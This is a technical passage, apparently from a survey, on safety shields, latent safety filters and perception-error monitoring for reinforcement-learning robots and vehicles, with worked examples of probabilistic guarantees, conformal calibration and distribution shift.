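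The shield's test ensures that $\Omega$ would permit the action in the true state with a probability of at least $\beta$. If $\Omega$ does permit it, the system stays in $C$ with a probability of at least $\gamma$. Each step therefore preserves safety with a probability of at least $\beta\gamma$, and $H$ steps do so with a probability of at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if a system that leaves $C$ can't return and $\Omega$ permits nothing outside $C$, because then knowing that the run has been safe so far can't make the action less likely to be permitted.

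In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test systems, $\gamma$ is 1, so the guarantee depends only on $\beta$ and the number of steps:

| Threshold $\beta$ | Guaranteed safety over 20 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If the shield allows any action with at least a 95% chance of being safe, it guarantees only a 36% chance that a 20-step run stays safe. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 20 steps in two seconds. To guarantee a 95% chance over the whole run, the threshold for each action would have to be about 99.7%, and the shield would block any action with more than about a 0.3% chance of being unsafe.

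The bound is pessimistic because it counts as an accident every action that $\Omega$ would have blocked, although many such actions do no harm. About two thirds of simulated runs of the taxiing aircraft avoided failure with a threshold of 0.95. Scarbro and Mangal describe the bound as a design certificate that gives little information when runs are long or the threshold is low.

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) obtain a bound of the same form for robots whose position varies continuously. Their filter represents the belief by thousands of sampled states and picks an action that keeps enough of them safe until the next measurement. If each interval between measurements is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, then $M$ intervals are safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$.

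A designer can choose the total risk first and calculate $\delta$ from it. For 95% safety over 100 measurements, $\delta$ can be at most 0.05%, which requires at least 1,950 samples the way Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction. The proof also assumes that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. They never observed a measurement doing so but have not ruled it out.

### What each shield requires

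The shields differ in how much the designer has to know about perception, and those that require less knowledge don't always need less computation.

| Shield | What the designer must supply | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | All possible transitions and observations, without probabilities | No accidents in any run, if the model omits nothing possible | Exponential in the number of states in the worst case, but before use; microseconds per decision |
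| Support-based, computed in parts | The same, and a way to split the model | The same, but the agent may get stuck | Lower, since each part is smaller |
| Conformal | A shield for known states and labelled calibration images | The predicted set contains the true state with probability $1-\alpha$ for images like those used in calibration; no proved limit on accidents | One look-up for each state in the predicted set |
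| Interval POMDP | Transition probabilities, a shield for known states, and labelled test images for every state | With probability $c$ over the data, at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$ over $H$ steps, unless the agent gets stuck | At least two linear programs per state at each step |

For the 16-state taxiing aircraft model, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, and it was too slow to use for a model with 344 states. Scarbro and Mangal also tried a faster version that follows up to 500 sampled beliefs. It took 21 milliseconds, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief. A shield that follows a single belief, calculated from the estimated error rates as if they were exact, took about 9 microseconds.

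The conformal and interval shields can leave the agent with no allowed action, because they apply a shield for known states to several possible states at once. Unlike the undivided support-based shield, they don't plan ahead to avoid situations in which those states require different actions. Scarbro and Mangal accept this because planning over ranges of beliefs would take far more computation.

All of these shields need a finite list of states and a correct model of how actions lead from one state to another, and none can guard against an obstacle that those states leave out. The conformal and interval shields also need images labelled with the true state. These are easy to collect in a simulator or on a marked taxiway, but much harder on an ordinary street.

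## Learning the safety limit from the agent's own observations

Shields and error margins rely on variables that a designer chooses, such as positions, speeds or cells on a map. Some hazards are hard to describe with such variables. To write a rule against spilling an open bag of sweets, a designer would need the shape of the bag, the position of every sweet and equations for how they slide. But a person can tell from a photograph whether sweets have fallen out. Some researchers therefore drop the hand-chosen variables and let the agent learn the limit from labelled observations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced one such method, the latent safety filter.

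### How a latent safety filter works

The filter consists of several neural networks, which engineers train on recordings of the robot at work:

- An encoder compresses each observation, such as a colour image and the arm's joint positions, into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$. Together with the encoder it forms a learned world model.
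- A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ outputs a positive number for a safe situation and a negative one for a failure. It learns from observations labelled safe or unsafe.
- A value function $V(z)$ estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and a safety policy picks those safest actions.

The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened, so the filter needs the value function to look ahead. Nakamura and colleagues take it from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control engineering for finding the states from which no action can prevent a failure. It rests on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

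$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}.$$

The maximum means that the robot takes the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment of the resulting future. A bag of sweets with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Situation | $\ell$ | Possible next situations | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | Upright, slight tilt | 1 |
| Slight tilt | 0.6 | Upright, steep tilt | 0.6 |
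| Steep tilt | 0.2 | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

At a steep tilt the sweets are still in the bag, so the classifier's output is positive. But every action leads to a spill, so the value is −1. Such situations correspond to the dangerous states that a shield finds by working backwards from accidents.

In practice, researchers use a discounted version, which Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, write as

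$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\big\}.$$

The expectation averages over random predictions. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, ensures that repeated calculation converges to a single answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the steep tilt would have a value of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.88$.

Nobody can list all the latent states, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates $V$ and the safety policy by training on sequences that the world model predicts. The robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training, but the recordings must contain spills.

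In use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and applies the rule

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V(z') > \epsilon, \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy, and the small threshold $\epsilon$ allows for some error in $V$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the filter lets the robot tilt the bag slightly but not steeply.

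### Hazards that nobody can write down

With this approach, a designer doesn't need a list of dangerous objects or a formula for danger. Hunt and colleagues' guard can't protect against an obstacle that its detector misses. A latent filter doesn't depend on such a list, and the label "spilled" covers every way of spilling, including ones the designer never thought of. The world model also learns how a soft bag or a pile of loose objects moves, which is hard to simulate.

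Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a task simple enough to solve exactly. Trained on 2,000 recordings, the filter distinguished safe from unsafe situations with an F1 score of 0.982. This score has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A filter trained on the car's true state performed comparably. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over red ones. The filter was safer than both an agent penalised for violations and a method based on constrained MDPs, and the arm could still do its task.

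On a real robot arm, the filter had to keep Skittles from falling out of an open bag while a person steered the arm remotely. It also worked with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds. One or two sweets occasionally fell out, probably because the cameras couldn't show where the sweets were inside the bag. The project page for *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a more severe failure when neither camera could see the bag's open end.

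Later work applies the method to other robots and hazards. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses it to keep a walking robot from colliding with things. Training fixes what counts as a failure in the original filter. Agrawal and colleagues instead let a user specify the situation to avoid with an image, such as one showing objects in a certain part of a table. During training, their filter treats any recorded image as a possible hazard, so it needs no retraining when the user picks a new hazard.

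### What happens to the proof

A shield's guarantee follows from a model and a computation that others can check, but a latent filter replaces both with learned approximations. Nobody has proved that the classifier recognises every failure, that the world model predicts correctly or that the learned $V$ solves the Bellman equation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks formal assurances and that any assurance holds only relative to the training data.

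*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which a result proved for the latent state also holds for the real system. A latent state counts as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. If every code the encoder produces is shared by safe and unsafe states, no latent state counts as safe and there is no safety guarantee to prove.

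Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how badly a proof about the latent state can mislead. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track that ends 2 metres either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on what the encoder keeps and on the force applied, so a latent model can predict it perfectly.

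Two runs began with the pole at the same angle. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states were identical throughout, so the controller applied identical forces. The first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that uses only the latent states and the actions can distinguish these runs. A check on prediction errors would not help either, because the errors are the same in both.

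Mootz and colleagues also calculate when a latent proof does carry over. Let $h(s)$ measure the safety of the true state, with negative values for unsafe states, and let $\phi(z)$ be the safety value that the proof uses. For each latent state, choose a reference state $s_z$ that produces it, with $\phi(z) \le h(s_z)$. Let $D(z)$ be the largest amount by which $h$ can fall between $s_z$ and any other state that the system can reach and that has the same latent state. Then

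$$h(s) \ge \phi(z) - D(z).$$

For example, if the reference distance to a stop sign is 20 metres and an encoder can't distinguish it from 16 metres, then $D$ is 4 metres. The designer must subtract this margin and a second one for errors in the latent dynamics model. In the cart example, $D$ is infinite, so no margin is enough.

The researchers then trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with the extra task of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This task cut the median estimate of the largest $D$ from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where $h$ is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra task still had a region in which the bound could show the cart to be safe, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it. The prediction error did not reflect this difference, and was somewhat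 larger on average for the encoders trained with the extra task. All the encoders received the cart's true state as input, so the results give little indication of how large $D$ would be for images. The margins were also estimated from samples, so they can't certify anything.

### Heat that a colour image doesn't show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested how real filters behave when the camera misses something that matters, in a study first titled *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* and later *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The study distinguishes estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the latent state doesn't show whether the system is breaking the limit now. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened but gives too little warning.

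One experiment studied estimation gaps using heat, which an infrared camera measures but a colour camera mostly misses. In a simulation, a vehicle could drive onto a hot plate but had to leave before the vehicle overheated. The colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left the plate. A filter trained only on colour images therefore learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where the images never showed a failure even as the vehicle burned. A filter that also received infrared images made the vehicle accelerate off the plate in time.

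Kim and colleagues measure such a gap by the share of the uncertainty about the safety label that an observation removes,

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X$ the observation and $H$ the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. For the simulated vehicle they estimated 0.18 for colour images and 0.91 for infrared ones. A classifier using only colour images still labelled 86% of them correctly, which could have reassured a designer who looked only at accuracy. Accuracy can be high simply because most situations are safe.

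The same thing happened with a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The training data were 180 recordings, and a program labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The safe response was to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues ran each filter 20 times:

| Images in training | Images in use | Runs in which the filter lifted the pan | Brightness when it intervened (mean ± standard deviation) |
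|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour as input, both as prediction targets | Colour | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The last row shows the researchers' proposed remedy. During training, the world model receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images as well. This can't add information to a colour image, and the measured share of uncertainty removed stayed low, at 0.15. But the model learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the filter could choose the right action even though it couldn't time it exactly. It intervened earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures.

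Huang (2025) reports a similar benefit in *PIGDreamer*, which gives a world model extra information during training only. The resulting agents were safer and performed better than agents trained with existing methods for hidden states.

### Spills that are visible only afterwards

To study prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was empty or contained rice. A camera shows rice on the table after a spill, but not whether there is any in the bottle. A touch sensor in the gripper gives some indication of that before a spill. They compared a world model that used only the camera with one that also used the touch sensor.

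When the two models disagreed about whether a sequence of actions would end in a spill, the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time and the camera-only model about 25%. Their overall F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.988 and 0.991, because averaging over easy cases hid the camera-only model's weakness.

Reconstructing a second kind of image doesn't help if the camera's view doesn't reveal what is in the bottle. Kim and colleagues instead adjusted the threshold with conformal prediction. They recorded 50 spills and noted the failure probability each model had predicted for the actions that caused them. To let through at most 12% of such actions, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these 50 probabilities. This gave a threshold of 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor, but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had often predicted a very low failure probability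 for actions that caused spills.

With these thresholds, both filters let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 runs (14%) with a filled bottle, close to the intended 12%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of runs and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration thus made the weaker, camera-only model about as safe as the better one, but only by blocking most harmless actions. The 12% limit is an average over calibration and new runs, and it holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones.

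### Caution that grows with prediction errors

A world model can also be wrong about how things move, even if its observations show everything that matters. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that latent filters may confidently classify unfamiliar dangerous situations as safe. Their filter treats a situation as unsafe if its several predictors disagree too much. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its own training target.

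Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that both signals can stay low while the model is wrong, because neither compares its predictions with what happened. Their filter does. At each step it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert.$$

From the recent errors, the filter calculates a radius $r$ and evaluates the next action by the worst latent state within that radius of the prediction:

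$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min\big\{V(z) : \lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le r\big\}.$$

The override rule then uses $\bar{V}$ instead of $V$. If the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. Poor predictions increase the radius, so the filter allows for worse outcomes and intervenes earlier.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which corrects itself during use. It is a quantile of past errors, and a parameter $\alpha_t$ sets the share of errors expected to exceed it. After each step,

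$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the uncapped radius and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four hits, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 20%. A maximum radius, set from recorded runs, prevents the filter from considering latent states that make no physical sense.

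Cao and Bansal prove that with probability at least $1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps in which the error exceeds the capped radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

over $T$ steps, where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are tolerances used in setting the maximum radius. In their simulated arm experiment these were 0.1 and 0.05. For 100 steps, the bound is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47$. The theorem thus allows errors outside the radius in almost half the steps, and in 30% of them even in a very long run. It also concerns prediction errors and not accidents. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

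The practical results are better than the theorem suggests. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The other filters let it hit an obstacle. Seo and colleagues' predictors made similar but wrong predictions, and the consistency signal stayed at zero for several steps. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away.

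In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. Cao and Bansal then delayed the observations or changed the time step of the world model. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate. Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

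The researchers tested four filters on a real arm by replaying 120 recordings of a robot throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half the throws had missed. Each filter received every recording, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, only the new filter and that of Seo and colleagues prevented many of the failures. When the observations arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The replays don't show whether the robot could have completed the task after a filter intervened.

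The filter computes its error signal by comparing a prediction with the encoder's reading of the next observation. If both leave out the position of the cart or the heat of the wax, they can match perfectly while the danger grows. The method therefore addresses wrong predictions, but it can't be relied on to close an estimation gap.

### What the training data must contain

A latent filter doesn't need the correct-perception assumption in its original form, because it has no state estimate that could equal the true state. But its output depends only on the latent state and the action, so when several true states share a latent state, each action must be either safe in all of them or unsafe in all of them. This condition is weaker than correct perception, since an encoder can satisfy it while confusing a red car with a blue one or misjudging the distance to an object too far away to matter.

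Whether an encoder meets the condition depends on the sensors and the training data. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a second encoder can recover safety information that the first one dropped, but not information that the observation never contained. The dependence on training data brings back much of the original assumption.

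The training labels have to be correct. In the wax experiment, they came from an infrared camera, even for the filter that never received an infrared image. If people had labelled the colour images by eye, the filter would have learned to avoid wax that looks melted, which isn't the same as wax that is too hot. Someone or something still has to perceive the hazard correctly, but during training instead of in use. This is an advantage because people can label recordings slowly and with better instruments than the robot will carry. But the researchers knew that heat was the danger and chose a sensor for it, much as the designer of a shield chooses a variable.

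The recordings must also contain enough failures. The tomato filter learned from 150 failed throws and 350 successful ones, and the vase filter from 1,286 failures among 3,000 simulated attempts. Spilled rice and squashed tomatoes do little harm, but a filter for a car would need recorded collisions or a very realistic simulator, so this approach still faces the problem that safe exploration was meant to solve.

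The approach removes the need to name every relevant object and variable, but it moves most of the perception assumption into the training data, where it is harder to test. An engineer can measure on a track whether a detector places a stop sign within 2 metres of its true position. The tomato filter's maximum radius of 4.5, however, is a distance between latent states and has no meaning outside that one world model.

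Some engineers use a learned world model only where no guarantee depends on it. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), the world model ranks the actions a robot might take, and a separate hand-specified shield rules out the forbidden ones, however wrong the ranking is. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the world model raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the shield alone. But the shield relies on an estimate of the free space around the robot, which Zhong and colleagues have to assume is as reliable as the sensor's specification states.

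## Whether perception error bounds hold once a system is in use

Error margins, conformal sets and interval shields all depend on figures that engineers measure before a system goes into use, such as the largest position error or the share of images that a network misreads. A guarantee that includes perception error holds only if those figures stay valid during use, which the theorems assume but do not prove.

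### Two kinds of shift

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways the data can change. In a control-based shift, the agent follows a different policy from the one that collected the data, so it visits different states, but the network's error rate in each state stays the same. In a deployment shift, these error rates change, for example because of fog or a dirty lens.

A control-based shift is enough to break exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction. Exchangeability means that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent images from a single source meet this condition, but calibration images collected under one policy are generally not exchangeable with a new image collected under another.

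Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted set misses an aircraft's true position in 3% of images near the centre of a taxiway and in 23% of images near an edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from the centre, the overall share of misses is

$$0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.23 = 0.05.$$

A new policy that spends half its time near the edges raises this share to 13%, although neither the network nor the weather has changed.

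The interval shield does not have this problem because it uses a separate range of error rates for each state. The rate near the edge is the same however often the aircraft goes there. But whether a state's error rate stays the same depends on how finely the model divides positions into states. Each state in Scarbro and Mangal's taxiway model covers a range of real positions. A policy that keeps the aircraft at one end of that range could produce harder images than the test data contained, and the error rate for that state would then change.

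Deployment shift can make both methods fail. In the earlier example, 5 errors in 100 test images gave an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. If fog raises the true error rate to 20%, the interval no longer contains it. More testing in clear weather would not help, because the interval's width accounts only for the limited number of test images. With 5,000 errors in 100,000 images, the interval would narrow to about 4.9% to 5.1%, which is even further from 20%.

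The shield's guarantee holds even if the error rates change from one step to the next, as long as they stay inside the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal tested this by searching for the rates within the intervals that caused the most failures. With those rates, 27% of 200 simulated taxiing runs failed, compared with 25.5% when the rates were drawn at random from the intervals. For the faster version of the shield that follows sampled beliefs, failures rose from 26.5% with random rates to 34.5%. Scarbro and Mangal did not test rates outside the intervals, and their comparison with the conformal shield assumed no shift.

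| Guarantee based on | If the agent's policy changes | If conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum error $\varepsilon$ | Holds if $\varepsilon$ covers every state the agent can reach | Can fail |
| Conformal sets | Can fail without a correction | Can fail |
| Intervals for error rates | Holds if each modelled state captures everything that affects perception | Holds only while the new rates lie inside the intervals |

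### Correcting for the agent's own policy

Scarbro and colleagues took the calibration images for their conformal shield by placing a robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway. A competent controller would keep the robot near the centreline most of the time. The predicted sets could therefore be more or less reliable in use than in calibration, depending on where the network makes its mistakes.

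Calibrating on the agent's own runs leads to a circular problem, because the error bound affects which images the agent receives, and those images determine the error bound. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) shows where this matters. The method records the largest estimation error in each of $M$ calibration runs,

$$S^{(j)} = \max_{k} \lVert x_k^{(j)} - \hat{x}_k^{(j)} \rVert,$$

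and sets the bound at a high quantile of these values. The bound then covers all the sampled moments of a new run at once, with a chosen probability, which is more useful than a separate probability for each image. But the calibration runs and the new run must come from the same closed loop, meaning the same controller acting under the same conditions. A designer who measures the bound and then installs a filter that uses it has changed the loop. The method also needs the true states during calibration.

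Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with a similar circle. Their problem is predicting pedestrians, not perceiving them, but the logic carries over. Pedestrians behave differently in front of a car that accelerates, so data collected with a slow car are not valid for a faster one. The method changes the car's plan in small steps and measures the pedestrians' behaviour after each step. In essence, the safety radius for the next plan is

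$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where $q_j$ is the radius that contained the pedestrians' deviations from their predicted paths under the current plan $\pi_j$, with the required probability. The constant $\beta$ limits how strongly pedestrians can react to a change of plan. If $q_j$ is 1.2 metres and the change could shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres, the next plan uses a radius of 1.4 metres.

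The designer has to know $\beta$ and must start with a plan that is already safe. To be 95% confident that the radius is sufficient in 95% of runs, the designer also needs at least 600 new runs for each change of plan, according to the formula in the paper. A reinforcement learning agent may change its policy thousands of times during training, so the method is probably practical only for occasional updates to a finished policy.

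Another correction reweights the calibration data. If a new policy visits the edges of the taxiway in 50% of steps instead of 10%, each edge image counts five times and each centre image about 0.56 times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting to find a policy whose risk stays within a limit, instead of only adapting the predicted sets to a fixed policy. Reweighting works only if the data include some edge images and someone can calculate how much more often the new policy produces them. It cannot correct for fog, because the calibration images all show clear weather.

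### Errors in ordinary and unfamiliar conditions

Learned perception can exceed a plausible error bound even in ordinary conditions. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) examined a widely used type of detector that finds road users in laser scans. They counted a frame as faulty if at least one vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in a corridor ahead of the car had no matching detection within 3 metres. The corridor was 50 metres long and extended 5.5 metres to each side. Of 6,019 test frames from real driving, 15% were faulty.

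With this detector and an error bound of 3 metres, the assumption behind Hunt and colleagues' guard would have failed in those frames. The figure doesn't measure how often the car would have been in danger, since many of the objects may not have affected its next decision. It also doesn't distinguish objects the detector missed entirely from those it placed too far away.

New places cause errors too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images of landing approaches to 22 runways, then tested it on images of 79 others. The network made an error in about 20% of the test images, before the researchers added any fog, blur or noise. The standard was strict, since a predicted box that overlapped the true one too little also counted as an error. Some images also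 lay outside the conditions the researchers had designed the system for.

Their data also show that it is hard to define the conditions to which an error rate applies. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set were inside the intended range of approach positions and angles, so the researchers removed the rest. An error rate measured on all the images would have partly reflected conditions the system was never meant to handle.

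Weather can matter more than any of these factors. In the driving simulator experiment described earlier, the car with uncorrected perception drove safely only in clear weather.

An error rate measured on ordinary images does not predict how often a network will err under deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the input. Bloomfield and Rushby note that changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify an image, and that small stickers can make it misread a traffic sign. A guarantee against an attacker needs an error bound that holds for everything the attacker can do to the sensors.

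### What comparing successive estimates can reveal

If a bound may fail in use, the system could at least try to notice when it does. The model monitor checks whether the change from one estimate to the next fits the equations of motion. If the estimated distance to a stop sign always contains the same error $e$, the error cancels out:

$$(d_t + e) - (d_{t+1} + e) = d_t - d_{t+1}.$$

In the running example, the car accelerates for half a second and should come 5.25 metres closer to the sign. Its true distance falls from 16 to 10.75 metres. The monitor's result depends on the pattern of the error:

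| Error in the distance | First estimate | Second estimate | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m too far | 18 m | 12.75 m | 5.25 m | Passes |
| Correct at first, then 2 m too far | 16 m | 12.75 m | 3.25 m | Fails if the tolerance is below 2 m |
| Always 12.5% too far | 18 m | 12.09 m | 5.91 m | Fails if the tolerance is below about 0.66 m |

The sudden jump is easy to detect. An error proportional to the distance leaves only a small trace, and the constant error, which made the car overrun the sign, leaves none.

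The tolerance can't be zero because sensors are noisy. In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer worked out how large it should be. If each reading can be wrong by up to $\Delta$, the monitor must accept a pair of readings whenever some true values within $\Delta$ of them fit the model. Two readings of a constant speed may therefore differ by up to $2\Delta$. This tolerance lets slow drift through because each reading may differ a little from the one before. Over $n$ steps, the pairwise check only limits the accumulated departure from the model to $2\Delta(n+1)$. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and ten steps, the limit is 11.

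Their second monitor catches drift earlier by keeping the range of true values that would explain all the readings so far. Suppose another car drives at a constant speed, and a sensor measures this speed to within 0.5 metres per second:

| Reading | Possible speeds from this reading | Possible speeds from all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 9.7 to 10.7 | 9.7 to 10.7 |
| 9.9 | 9.4 to 10.4 | 9.7 to 10.4 |
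| 10.8 | 10.3 to 11.3 | 10.3 to 10.4 |
| 11.2 | 10.7 to 11.7 | none |

Consecutive readings differ by at most 1, so every pairwise check passes. But no constant speed fits all four readings, so the monitor that keeps a history raises an alarm at the fourth.

Even this monitor can't detect that a sensor has always read 2 metres per second too high, because the sensor's readings are consistent with each other. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their monitors preserve safety if the sensors are not faulty, meaning that no reading is ever wrong by more than $\Delta$. They leave fault detection and outlier correction to sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors. The monitor therefore checks the equations of motion assuming that the error bound holds, and can't establish the bound itself.

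An undetected bias can also cause software that tracks an object to keep failing after the bias ends. In a simulation in *Robust Filtering* (2025), a standard tracking filter with no bias detection lost the object when the sensor readings contained both a bias and isolated outliers, and it did not recover after the bias ended. A filter designed for such faults kept track of the object. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that an attacker can introduce a bias gradually to make its onset harder to detect.

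Finding a constant error requires an independent source of information, such as a second sensor or a landmark at a known position. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, wrote that no formal approach to monitoring a whole perception system existed at the time. They proposed representing the available diagnostic information as a graph and proved guarantees for algorithms that use the graph to identify faults. A system with only one estimate has less diagnostic information. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) still describes a gap in research on methods, beyond simple thresholds, for judging a state estimator's health from its output alone.

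A failed check also doesn't show whether the equations or the estimates are wrong, and the right response depends on which it is. Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm lifts its restrictions after a failed check, which makes sense only if the equations are wrong. If only the estimates are wrong, the restrictions may still be sound, and lifting them needlessly removes the agent's protection. When a sensor fault is the more likely cause, a fallback such as braking makes more sense, if stopping is safe.

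### Monitors that learn to recognise faults

Other monitors look for signs of error in the perception network's internal activity. Yatbaz and colleagues summarised the activity of their detector's internal layers in each frame and trained a second network to recognise the patterns that accompany missed objects. Their monitor uses four frames in a row because a gradual change, such as another vehicle slowly blocking the view, often causes the detector to miss an object.

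The standard measure for such a monitor is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor with only one frame. An alarm based on the detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector recognises with high confidence.

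To catch more faults, the designer has to accept more false alarms:

| Share of faulty frames caught | Share of sound frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Out of 1,000 frames, about 152 would be faulty. At the strictest of these settings, the monitor would catch about 145 of them but also raise about 643 false alarms. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move, because it would brake in about 788 of the 1,000 frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

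Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor on the runway images. The first used the aircraft's position and angles to check whether it was on a normal approach. The second measured the brightness, colour saturation, edges and overall complexity of each image and rejected any with extreme values compared with the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal activity resembled its activity during correct detections.

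Each type of monitor misses something that another might catch. Fog doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the first monitor can't detect it. The second can reject an unusually bright image that the network would have read correctly, and accept an ordinary-looking one that the network misreads. The third addresses the network's errors most directly, but it performed less well on images with added fog, blur or noise. Those are the conditions in which a bound measured in clear weather is most likely to fail.

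A constant error can also escape the adaptive latent filters described earlier, if it affects the prediction and the observation equally.

### Evidence from accidents

There appears to be no public accident record of a reinforcement learning agent working behind a shield in regular service. The agents in the experiments described so far ran in simulators, in games or on robots in controlled tests. Official investigations of other automated systems are only indirect evidence, but they show how perception faults affect decisions outside the laboratory.

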